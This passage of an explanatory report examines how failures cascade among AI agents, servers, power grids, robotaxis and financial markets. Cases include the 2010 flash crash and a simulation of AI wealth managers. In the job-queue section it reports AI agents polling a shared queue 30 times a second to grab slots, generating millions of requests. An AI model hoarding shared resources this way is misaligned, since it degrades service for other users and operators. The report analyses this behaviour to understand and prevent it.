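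Shared traits also make agents react alike to what others do. In the experiments by Ezaki and colleagues, the record showed that server A had successfully handled one agent's request. Agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 sent 45 per cent of their requests to A without this record and all of them with it. Each agent used correct evidence sensibly, but together they overloaded A and left server B idle. Trading agents with the same selling rule could also react alike to a falling price, as "Losses passed on through debts and prices" discusses.

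The rule agents share can be arbitrary. In another of these tests, Sol used the meaningless number in its prompt as a threshold. It never chose B in 150 decisions where the number was below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of 66 where the number was higher. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) reports similar rules based on random identifiers. Given the same identifiers, Sol and Google's Gemini models made the same choice 91 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent expected by chance. Models from different makers can therefore share such a rule, although the study did not test mixed groups.

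### When diversity would fail to help

A mix of models gives no protection against an input that misleads all of them. If a supplier writes "04/03" to mean 4 March and every model reads it as 3 April, the supplier has to write the date more clearly.

Diversity can also make it easier for a few people's actions to spread, as Watts found when thresholds varied. If all 100 people in Granovetter's square had a threshold of 5, one person breaking a window would not start a riot, but five people acting at once would bring in everyone else. Mixing models makes it less likely that one event pushes all the agents past their thresholds together, but it may add some agents that will act after seeing a single contact do so.

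Johnson (2026) reports in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that diversity can also increase overload. Seven agents running on small, old models such as GPT-2 competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. When it could serve fewer than about half, mixed groups overloaded it more often than a group of identical agents did.

However, the identical agents were only simulated in a calculation, where each chose independently at random, with odds set to match the capacity. Real copies of a model would all see the same history and shift their choices together. When identical agents learned from results in Johnson's calculation, they did worst of all under scarcity. The experiment therefore supports independent, well-calibrated choices more than it supports using a single model.

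Agents running on the same model can make different choices, as they did in the groups with different numbers in their prompts. But Claude Haiku 5.5 always chose server A, whatever number its prompt contained.

Acting alike did not always cause harm. When Ezaki and colleagues cut the waiting jobs from nine to six, or gave the agents a second round, server A could process every job in time.

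## Overload, when a failed or busy part shifts its work to others

An overload cascade, like the one that took down two booking services in the bicycle maker's story, spreads as extra work. A part can therefore fail without copying anything or making a mistake. Correcting the date in the supply log would not have restored either service.

### How a failure passes on its load

Motter and Lai's *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002) introduced a simple model of load redistribution. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of something, such as data or energy, along the shortest path between them. A node's load L is the number of shortest paths that run through it, and its capacity is

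C = (1 + α)L

The tolerance α (alpha) is a node's spare capacity as a share of its normal load. When a node fails, its traffic takes other paths and adds to the load on the nodes along them. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity also fails, and the traffic moves again.

In a simpler example, ten identical servers each normally handle 80 requests a second and can handle up to 100, so α is 0.25. If some fail, the others share all 800 requests a second equally.

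| Servers lost | Requests per remaining server | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | Normal service |
| 1 | 88.9 | The rest cope |
| 2 | 100 | The rest cope, with nothing to spare |
| 3 | 114.3 | The other seven fail |

In general, a group of n servers can survive the loss of up to nα/(1 + α) of them, which here is two.

How servers share work matters as much as their spare capacity. If each failed server passed all its work to the next in line, one failure would leave its neighbour with 160 requests a second. The neighbour would then fail, leaving the next server with 240, and soon all ten would be down.

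Load is rarely as even as in this example. Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few hubs had many links. With a tolerance of 0.2, removing the node with the highest load shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others, while removing a random node usually did little damage. In networks where every node had three links, no cascade occurred even with a tolerance of 0.05. On a map of the power grid of the western United States, removing one heavily loaded node left less than half of the grid connected, even though every node could carry twice its normal load.

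Overload can also skip over the neighbours of a failed part. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, point out that electricity from a failed line moves to parallel lines, so the next failure may be hundreds of miles away. In grid models, the order of failures also affects the sizes of blackouts. According to Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020), in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, blackouts come in many sizes when a model removes one overloaded line at a time, but cluster around two sizes when it removes all overloaded parts at once.

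### How retries use up spare capacity

Software that gets no answer often sends its request again. Suppose a fault makes one request in ten fail at random, and the senders repeat each request until it succeeds. Each request then takes an average of 1/(1 − 0.1), or 1.11, attempts, and the ten servers receive 889 requests a second instead of 800. If one server fails, each of the other nine gets 98.8 requests a second, but if two fail, each of the remaining eight gets 111 and fails too. The retries reduce the number of servers the system can lose from two to one. If one request in five fails, all ten servers are already full and the system cannot lose any.

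Retries can also keep a system overloaded after engineers have repaired the original fault. Suppose the ten servers can handle 1,000 requests a second in total, and they stay up when overloaded and reject the requests they can't serve. Rejecting a request takes a tenth as much work as serving one, and every rejected sender tries again a second later. If 800 new requests arrive each second and 2,000 senders are waiting to retry, the servers have just enough capacity to serve 800 requests a second and reject the other 2,000, since 800 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 1,000, so the backlog stays the same. If the backlog is any larger, rejections take up so much work that the servers complete fewer than 800 requests a second, and the backlog grows.

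With three of the ten servers down, the backlog passes a tipping point of 2,000 after 11 seconds. From then on, restoring all three servers ends the overload only if the senders also retry less often or give up.

### AI agents that flooded a job queue

AI agents can generate this kind of traffic even when nothing has failed. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that asked 30 times a second whether their jobs could run. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs.

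If free slots go to whoever asks first, each agent gains by asking more often. Once they all do, none has an advantage, but the extra traffic remains.

The run doesn't show how many jobs the flood of requests prevented, because Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have accepted or what happened when agents asked less often. If the system could accept at most 117 jobs, the agents wasted many requests but lost no jobs.

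Anthropic suggests giving agents a central forum where they can agree on rules, and says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. An agreement to ask once a minute instead of 30 times a second would cut each agent's requests by a factor of 1,800. But agents would be tempted to break it, since one that kept asking at the old rate would get nearly every free slot. A queue that served agents in order of arrival would remove this temptation, because asking again would not move an agent forward. "How the size of a cascade can be limited" covers limits on request rates and the use of spare capacity.

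### When two networks need each other

Parts can also fail because they lose something they depend on. For example, power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which each node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if it is connected to the largest working cluster in its own network and its partner also works.

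Suppose a storm destroys some power stations. Their computers stop, which breaks the computer network into fragments. The computers in the small fragments stop too, and so do the power stations that depend on them. This breaks up the power network further, and the failures go back and forth until neither network loses any more nodes.

Son, Grassberger and Paczuski (2011), in *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?*, reduced the outcome to a short equation for large random networks. Let z be the average number of links per node in each network, and S the share of nodes that still work at the end. For a single network,

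S = 1 − e^(−zS)

and for two interdependent networks,

S = (1 − e^(−zS))²

The expression 1 − e^(−zS) is the probability that a node has at least one link to the working cluster. With two networks, the node needs such a link in both, so the probability is squared.

| Average links, z | Working share, single network | Working share, interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 0 |
| 2.4 | 88% | 0 |
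| 2.5 | 89% | 62% |
| 3 | 94% | 85% |
| 4 | 98% | 96% |

The working part of a single network shrinks gradually to nothing as z falls to 1. In the interdependent pair, 51 per cent of nodes work just above z = 2.455 and none work just below it. A small working cluster cannot sustain itself in the pair because each node needs a link to the cluster in both networks. If 1 per cent of nodes work and z is 2.4, a node has about a 2.4 per cent chance of such a link in one network, but only about a 0.06 per cent chance in both.

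Random failures lower z, because surviving nodes lose their links to the failed ones. If each network starts with four links per node, the pair collapses once 39 per cent of nodes have failed at random, whereas a single such network collapses only once 75 per cent have failed.

Hubs make a single network more robust to random failures, but Buldyrev and colleagues found that hubs make interdependent networks more fragile. A hub can depend on a very sparsely connected node in another network, and when that node fails, the hub fails too.

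Close to the tipping point, the cascade slows almost to a halt before it speeds up again and destroys the rest of the network. Valdez and colleagues see this slowdown as a chance to stop the cascade with few resources. It also means operators can't assume that the danger has passed when failures slow down.

### How far the model applies to real infrastructure

Whether the collapse is sudden depends on how the links are arranged. Son and colleagues found a sudden collapse in random networks, but in grid-shaped networks, where nodes link only to those nearby, the collapse was gradual, even more so than in a single grid. Roads and telephone lines also mostly connect nearby places, so they may behave more like grids. *Percolation in real interdependent networks* (2015) shows that networks with most of their links in common also fail gradually, and gives examples of real systems that have a common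 core of high-quality links.

Korkali and colleagues question whether dependence is harmful. They simulated the Polish power grid, with 2,383 nodes, and connected it to a communication network that let a control centre reduce supply or demand when lines became overloaded. After 5 per cent of nodes failed at random, more connections between the two networks made the power supply more robust, even when power cuts could disable the communication equipment. More connections made it less robust only in an extreme version where every communication failure immediately shut down the connected part of the grid. In the model by Buldyrev and colleagues, the communication network carries failures but can't stop them, so more connections always make the system less robust.

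The simulation is also simplified, because its control centre chooses the best possible response and a real one may not. In their review, Valdez and colleagues, who include two of the original model's inventors, accept that such models show possible mechanisms but don't predict how a particular system will behave.

### Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

Korkali and colleagues recommend backup batteries for traffic signals on important roads, so that a power cut does not also stop traffic. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many of the city's signals. Exponent's *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026), an engineering report for the power company PG&E, traces the cut to an electrical fault and fire at a substation at about 1:04 p.m. More than 120,000 customers were without power at the peak, which KTVU's *San Francisco power outage* puts at around 4 p.m.,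 when PG&E turned off more of the system to protect firefighters.

Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. The assistant advises the car but does not drive it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the blackout, reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but that a spike in requests had created a backlog.

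According to Waymo's filing to the state regulator (Waymo, 2026), requests rose well above their usual level at around 5 p.m. and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at dark intersections while waiting for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and tried to park its cars or return them to their depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars.

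The work then spread to the city's emergency staff. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of several city departments, reports that emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, on a day when the dispatchers received about 40 per cent more emergency calls than usual. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo blocked its way, and another Waymo held up a fire crew heading to a fire. Waymos blocked public transport in at least seven incidents, one of which delayed a vehicle by 41 minutes.

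The city identified 42 reported incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended its service. Cars may still have been crossing dark intersections with passengers or on the way to a depot. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, Waymo told a city hearing that it had not immediately cancelled trips in progress.

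Waymo and the city disagree about when the trouble began. Waymo reported no notable problems in the first hours, but the city's emergency management director told the hearing that problems with the robotaxis began "almost immediately". At 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the substation had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews. Waymo also dates the first dark signals to noon, an hour before the fault at the substation.

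### Which links in the chain are inferred

Waymo's account shows that requests surged, answers slowed and cars waited. It is harder to tell whether the assistants simply had too much work, because Waymo has not published the number of requests or how many assistants were working that day. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. If each request took 30 seconds, which is only an assumption, 70 assistants could answer 140 a minute. If 829 cars all asked in the same minute, the last would wait almost six minutes, even if no cars in other cities needed help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies a senator questioned, including Waymo, disclosed how often assistants step in.

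Poor mobile connections may also have delayed the answers. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, a local news article, quotes an early statement in which Waymo gave the outage's effect on "local connectivity" as part of the cause. In its later accounts, Waymo mentions only the surge in requests. The surge may not explain all of the hotline's long waits, since the city also describes an earlier incident, in June 2025, in which five calls to the hotline brought no effective response.

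The power cut was a common cause, because hundreds of cars running the same software encountered the same dark traffic signals. But if the cars were waiting for the same assistants, each car that cautiously asked for help also delayed the answers to others and could keep them stopped.

Cars could also hold each other up on the road. Smith, a legal scholar, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the blocked cars also asked for help, they would have added to the backlog, much as retries add to an overload. Smith speculates that a poor system for sorting requests could have caused delays that led to further delays. Waymo mentions in its filing that some cars stopped behind other stationary vehicles, but does not give the number of requests these stops caused.

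The effect on traffic is the least certain part. Dark traffic signals would have caused jams without any robotaxis, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the city's train and light-rail systems also had to cut service. SFMTA acknowledges that the robotaxis' effects are hard to separate from the outage's. The rise from six to 42 incidents suggests that the robotaxis had an effect, but it doesn't measure how much of the city's congestion they caused. People may have been quicker to report a stopped car during a blackout, which would raise the count, but busy city staff probably recorded too few incidents.

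Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. These changes probably wouldn't have helped much on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), some ran out of power and needed towing.

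## Losses passed on through debts and prices

A firm that cannot pay its debts passes the loss on to its creditors, who may then be unable to pay their own debts. In the bicycle maker's story, unpaid debts spread the damage to a paper mill, and a rising price spread it to a skateboard maker. Economists have modeled both routes to show when a loss shrinks as it spreads and when it grows.

### Who gets paid when firms owe each other

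The standard model of debts in a network comes from Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*. It has three rules. A firm never pays more than it has, and its owners keep nothing until it has paid its debts in full. If it cannot pay in full, its creditors divide what it has in proportion to what it owes each of them. As a formula, firm i pays

pᵢ = min(Lᵢ, eᵢ + Σ πⱼᵢpⱼ)

Here Lᵢ is firm i's total debt, and eᵢ is what it has apart from payments by other firms in the network. The sum is what the other firms pay it, where πⱼᵢ is the share of firm j's debt owed to firm i. Each firm's payment depends on other firms' payments, so the formula has to be solved for all firms at once. A list of payments that does this is called a clearing payment vector. Eisenberg and Noe proved that one always exists and gave an efficient method for finding it.

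In a chain of debts, the calculation takes only one pass. Suppose A has 4 and owes B 10, B has 2 and owes C 8, and C has 1 and owes an outsider 5.

| Firm | Has | Receives | Owes | Pays | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

A and B default, but the outsider gets the full 5. If A had been able to pay, B and C would each have had 4 left over. A's shortfall of 6 wipes out B's 4, and the remaining 2 comes out of C's 4. The loss passed on shrinks at each step, and the owners of B and C together lose the 6 that A lacked.

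The result changes if default itself is costly, for example because a bankrupt firm has to sell its machines in a hurry. Suppose each default destroys half of the defaulter's assets. A then pays only 2. B has 2 + 2 = 4, loses half and pays 2. C has 1 + 2 = 3, which is less than it owes, so it also defaults, loses half and pays the outsider 1.5.

In this version, the owners of B and C together lose 8 and the outsider loses 3.5, for a total of 11.5. A's original shortfall accounts for 6 of this, and the three defaults add the other 5.5. Debts alone would only pass the original loss on, but default costs increase it. A rescue can therefore save more than the amount given. Someone who gives C an extra 2 just before it defaults saves the outsider 3.5, whereas without default costs the gift would only move money from one party to another.

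When debts run in a circle, more than one set of payments can be possible. If X and Y owe each other 4 and neither has any money, they could both pay the same amount, anywhere from 0 to 4. Eisenberg and Noe's payments are therefore unique only under mild conditions. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2022), a later paper with the same main title, rules out multiple outcomes by assuming that no payments start without outside money.

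With default costs, the outcome is ambiguous again even when both firms have money. If X and Y each have 1, both can pay in full. But if default destroys half of everything a firm has, including what it has just received, a second outcome is also consistent, in which both default and each pay 1. Which outcome occurs may depend on whether each firm expects the other to pay.

The clearing model also leaves out the harm a weakened firm can cause while it still pays its debts. In DebtRank, a measure covered in "How to measure one agent's effect on the whole", a damaged firm passes on some of the damage even before any firm defaults.

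### When more links help and when they hurt

A bank that lends to many others loses little when one of them fails, but it is exposed to more failures. Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in financial networks*, found that a network of such banks can be robust yet fragile, with cascades that are rare but can be enormous.

In one model, banks lend to one another at random, each bank divides its lending equally among its borrowers, and a loan to a failed bank is a total loss. Suppose a bank has lent 20 units to other banks and has a buffer (its assets minus its debts) of 3 units. If it has five borrowers, a single default costs it 4 units and it fails. If it has ten, it survives one default, which costs it 2 units, but a second default brings its total loss to 4 units and it fails.

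This is a version of Watts's threshold model in which the bank fails once more than 15 per cent of its borrowers have failed. Extra links therefore make cascades rarer but larger, as in Watts's dense networks. Gai and Kapadia likewise warn that surviving large shocks in the past is no guide to the effect of the next one.

Falling prices can bring down the same bank sooner. If it also owns 80 in mortgages and their resale price drops by 2 per cent, its buffer shrinks from 3 to 1.4. One default among ten borrowers is then enough to make the bank fail.

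*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that the effect of extra links also depends on the size of the first loss. A simplified version of its model has six banks. Each owes other banks 10 in total, and other banks owe it 10. Each also earns 11 and must pay 10 to outside creditors, such as depositors, before it pays other banks, which leaves 1 to spare. The first loss is a fall in one bank's earnings.

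| Who owes whom | Banks that default if one loses 3.5 | Banks that default if one loses 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank owes all the others equally | 1 | 6 |
| Each bank owes only the next one in a ring | 3 | 6 |
| Two separate groups of three | 3 | 3 |

Each of the six banks can absorb a loss of 1, so together they can absorb 6. When one bank loses 3.5, it absorbs 1 and passes the other 2.5 on to its creditors. If it has five creditors, each loses 0.5 and survives. In the ring, its only creditor bears the whole 2.5, defaults and passes on 1.5. A loss of 8 is more than the six banks can absorb together, so all of them default in a network that links them all.

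Splitting the banks into groups saves three of them but does not reduce the total loss of 8. When all six are linked, the banks bear 6 of that loss and the first bank's outside creditors bear 2. With separate groups, the banks bear 3 and the outside creditors bear 5. A government that wanted to protect depositors might therefore prefer to have all six banks linked, even though all six would fail.

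These results rest on strong assumptions. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that all banks are equally large, that loans between them have no collateral, and that outside creditors are repaid first. A bank that has to end its investments early recovers only part of their value, and in the six-bank example it recovers nothing. Gai and Kapadia keep the network fixed while losses spread, because they expect a crisis to move too fast for banks to react. Banks that have time to stop lending to a doubtful borrower can protect themselves, but they may also cause that borrower to default.

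### Which arrangements between agents resemble debts

Two features of debt produce these results. A creditor with a large enough buffer can absorb a loss without passing it on, and creditors split the shortfall, so each loses less when there are more of them. Other arrangements between agents may have both features, one, or neither.

AI agents that buy on credit for their firms create ordinary debts. Promises of scarce resources can work like debts too. Suppose an AI agent has promised a total of 100 hours of computing time to ten others, and its own supplier delivers only 80. It can cut everyone's share by a fifth, and those with hours to spare can still keep their own promises.

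Slack in a schedule absorbs part of a delay, as a buffer absorbs part of a loss. But a delay is not divided among the teams it affects. If a part arrives three days late, all ten teams waiting for it wait three days, and adding more teams would not shorten the delay for any of them.

A false claim spreads differently from a loss on a debt. An agent that repeats a wrong delivery date still has it, every reader receives the whole error, and correct entries elsewhere in a reader's records do not offset it. An overloaded booking service also harms its users without owing them a fixed amount.

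It would therefore be a mistake to add links to a network of AI agents on the grounds that links can make banks safer. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about firms that supply one another with goods. In models where effects are proportional, the risk of a large downturn depends on how unevenly connected the firms are, not on how densely they are linked.

### How forced selling spreads through a price

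Two investors with no contract between them can still harm each other if they own the same asset. Suppose a fund has shares worth 100 and a loan of 80, and its lender caps the loan at 80 per cent of the shares' value. If the price falls by 5 per cent, the shares are worth 95 and the fund's own stake falls to 15. With a stake of 15, the fund can hold shares worth at most 75, so it has to sell shares worth 20, four times its loss.

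That sale lowers the price for everyone else who owns the shares. Another fund with a similar loan may now breach its own limit and sell too, but an investor without debts can wait for the price to recover. If a fund sells a different asset to repay its lender, the owners of that asset lose money too.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, gives a formula for how far the price falls in total. Let κ (kappa) be the further fall that each 1 per cent fall causes through forced sales, also in per cent. An initial fall of Δp then grows to

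Δp + κΔp + κ²Δp + … = Δp / (1 − κ)

With κ at 0.5, an initial fall of 2 per cent grows to 4 per cent, and with κ at 0.8 it grows to 10 per cent. κ works like a reproduction number for price falls, and if it reaches 1, the formula puts no limit on the fall. κ rises with the share of the market that follows such selling rules, so the market becomes unstable when that share reaches a critical level.

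The formula assumes that every extra sale moves the price by the same amount. In real markets, a sale four times as large tends to move the price only about twice as far. Later sales then add less and less to the price change, which can keep a cascade from growing without limit.

Investors following formulas have sold this way before. Kohli notes that in October 1987, investors had between $60 billion and $90 billion in shares under "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling as prices fell, and that a few institutions did much of the selling. In August 2007, funds that chose shares by computer held similar positions and sold them at the same time.

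### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In the flash crash, several kinds of trading program reacted to one another through a market. The most detailed official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

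Share prices were already falling that day because of worries about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later, a mutual fund company, identified in news reports as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against losses on its shares.

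The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts each minute equal to 9 per cent of the number the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of a large order, but this time the program took about 20 minutes.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, about the most they usually hold, and from 2:41 they sold about 2,000 of them. Trading volume rose, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. The price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes. Other traders bought the cheap E-minis and sold the corresponding shares, so the fall spread to the stock market.

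Then the high-frequency traders began passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9 per cent rule, the fund's program had to sell about 2,400 more contracts in response to this volume alone. The program used volume to measure how much the market could absorb, but there were hardly any new buyers. Offers to buy dropped to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

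At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

The worst falls in individual shares came later. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had programmed their systems to pause after sharp price moves so that people could check what was happening. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but together they removed buyers from the market. Falling prices also triggered investors' stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price drops to a chosen level. Some shares had no real offers to buy left, so sales went through at placeholder prices as low as one cent. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

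### What caused the crash and what ended it

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before, covering more than 15,000 accounts. It identified 16 high-frequency traders and a larger group of slower market makers, both of which bought and sold all day without holding much for long. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000, so the order exceeded their capacity in the previous section's sense.

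The high-frequency traders also behaved much as usual. The relationship between price changes and their trading did not change significantly during the crash, although it did for the market makers. This is evidence against a malfunction or a sudden change of strategy in the high-frequency programs. Even so, their usual rapid selling added to the pressure when few others were buying.

The exchange's owner, CME Group, disputed the fund's role, arguing that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's trading and less than 9 per cent of the trading while the order ran (*CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions*, 2010). But volume is a poor measure of the fund's role when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who meant to keep their positions sold about 30,000 more contracts than similar investors bought. The fund sold about 35,000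 in that time, enough to account for the whole difference.

Other investors together sold even more than the fund, and the market was already short of buyers, so the fund was not the only cause. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit".

In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with market manipulation. They alleged that he had placed large sell orders he did not intend to trade, a practice known as spoofing, and that these orders had contributed to the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, found it highly unlikely that they had. Sarao's orders were priced well above the market, and on the days the researchers studied, such orders had little or no effect on later prices. The researchers could not rule out that some trading programs watched for such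 orders and withdrew because of them. Their simulation supported the regulators' explanation that a large, rapid sale in a nervous market caused the crash.

The five-second pause may have helped the market recover, since the recovery followed almost at once. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the exchange designed the pause for cases in which stop orders would trigger one another and push the price beyond a fixed range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning, which gave buyers time to come forward before the next sale.

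The pause probably helped, but this single case cannot prove it. It began just as the price reached its lowest point, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that a change in how the data feed labelled trades may also have helped. Reports of trades in a large index fund had been arriving later and later, and traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices they saw. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to mark these reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the pause may itself have helped the feed catch up.

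The pause in E-mini trading did not stop the fund's program, which sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts by about 2:51 while prices were rising fast. The fund's selling had helped push the market down, but it no longer did so once buyers had returned. The pause also did not prevent the collapse in individual shares, which traded elsewhere.

### A simulation of AI wealth managers

Language-model agents already manage real money and serve ordinary investors, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). If many people hand their savings to such agents, the agents could all sell at once. Kohli simulated this danger in a study published in October 2026. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and no large-scale data on real agents' trades exist to compare them with.

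On each simulated day, agents form views on 20 stocks, check their clients' risk and trade. They reconsider what to hold only when a client consults them, which happens more often after large price moves. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when market volatility exceeds the client's limit. Thirty per cent sell half of a client's shares when the portfolio has fallen more than 15 per cent from its peak. The agents' trades move prices, which affect the next day's risk checks.

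Kohli based the model on real figures where possible. Apart from the agents' effect on them, prices move as those of 20 large US companies did between 1990 and 2022. The AI providers' market shares match chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5 per cent. Kohli used tests of real AI models to set how much of the variation in the models' views is common to all providers, which is 48 per cent. The agents replace their clients' portfolios about once a year, fairly close to the 75 per cent a year that researchers have found for households. The share of the market that the agents manage is a guess, so Kohli varied it from 1 to 15 per cent, with 5 per cent as the standard case.

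The main outcome is the five-day market fall that the agents themselves cause, measured at the level that only the worst 1 per cent of periods exceed. It was 0.62 per cent when agents managed 1 per cent of the market, 1.41 per cent when they managed 5 per cent and 2.16 per cent when they managed 15 per cent. Ordinary volatility rose only from 19.5 to 19.7 per cent a year at the highest share, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss these larger falls.

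The agents' speed made the falls larger. Kohli compared the agents with an older type of automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client about once a month, on different days for different clients. The AI agents caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large. These ratios come from only three runs per setting, and at a 5 per cent share the margin of error was ±0.79, so the true gap could be small or much larger.

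### Why different models did not prevent the selling

The average correlation between two agents' views was about 0.49. The variance formula in "Correlated behaviour, when agents act alike without influencing each other" then implies that, however many clients there were, the agents' average view varied about as much as the average view of two independent investors. Even if no two clients shared a provider, the equivalent number of independent investors would rise only to 3.5.

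Yet replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones made no difference to the market-wide falls. An agent that starts to favor one stock usually sells another to buy it. Agents with the same view therefore crowd into the same stocks without selling the market as a whole. The risk rules do make them sell everything at once, and those rules respond to the same market volatility whichever model an agent runs on.

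Having several providers helped when only one of them failed. Kohli gave agents a falsely pessimistic view of the market for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05 per cent when the error affected only a dominant provider, but by 0.19 per cent when it affected one of ten equal providers. An error that reached every provider caused a fall of over 1.2 per cent, whether there was a dominant provider or ten equal ones.

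### What reduced the selling

Kohli tested each remedy on the same simulated markets and clients. The table shows how much each remedy changed the fall that agents cause in the worst 1 per cent of periods, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Remedy | Change in the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) |
| More personal views for each client | +6% (±3) |
| Large random variations in views | +12% (±4) |
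| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Limit on agents' total daily trading | −35% (±4) |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% (±6) |
| Spread trades, trading limit and different settings together | −63% (±4) |

The random variations also made agents trade far more, which cost clients about 2.3 per cent a year. The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients. The trading limit took effect on about 15 per cent of days when used alone but on fewer than 1 per cent with the other two measures, because the agents then seldom traded enough to reach it.

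In Kohli's simulation, every agent sees the same rise in volatility, so agents with the same limit all sell on the same day. Varying the limits helped because some agents then sell later or not at all. In Watts's model, where a single agent acts first, varied thresholds instead make large cascades more likely.

The best remedy depended on which rule the agents followed. When all agents used volatility limits, varying the settings reduced the falls by 65 per cent, while spreading the trades reduced them by 19 per cent. When all agents sold after a 15 per cent loss, spreading the trades reduced the falls by 34 per cent, while varying the settings had no clear effect. A simpler calculation in the same paper had favoured spreading the trades under volatility limits, because it assumed that agents react mainly to volatility they cause themselves, which slower trading would reduce. In the full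 simulation, most of the volatility came from the market.

Kohli also replayed seven real downturns with agents managing 10 per cent of the market. In the crash of early 2020, when the 20 stocks fell by 39.7 per cent, the agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. The combined remedy reduced this to 2.5 points, though with a wide margin of error. In the slower decline of 2008, prices bottomed out 1.5 points higher with the agents than without them, because the agents had sold early and started buying back before the low.

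Kohli tested whether regulators could spot the danger in advance, using an index built from the agents' total trading, public prices and an estimate of how strongly trades move prices. Across 240 simulated markets, the index explained 56 per cent of the variation in later falls, while the concentration of providers explained none. Regulators would need trading totals from all the platforms to calculate the index, but no client's records.

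The combined remedy reduced the falls by 59 to 70 per cent under 14 other sets of assumptions, including larger price effects and risk rules for every agent. These checks changed the model's settings but kept its structure. All 20 stocks have the same market value, and the model includes no bonds or small companies, whose prices react more strongly to large sales.

The simulation represents the rest of the market only as a formula for how far each trade moves the price. Real traders could learn to expect the agents' selling. They might then sell first, which would deepen the fall, or wait to buy at a lower price, which would limit it. Language models might also explain a fall to worried clients and talk them out of selling, or alarm them further, but the simulated agents can do neither.

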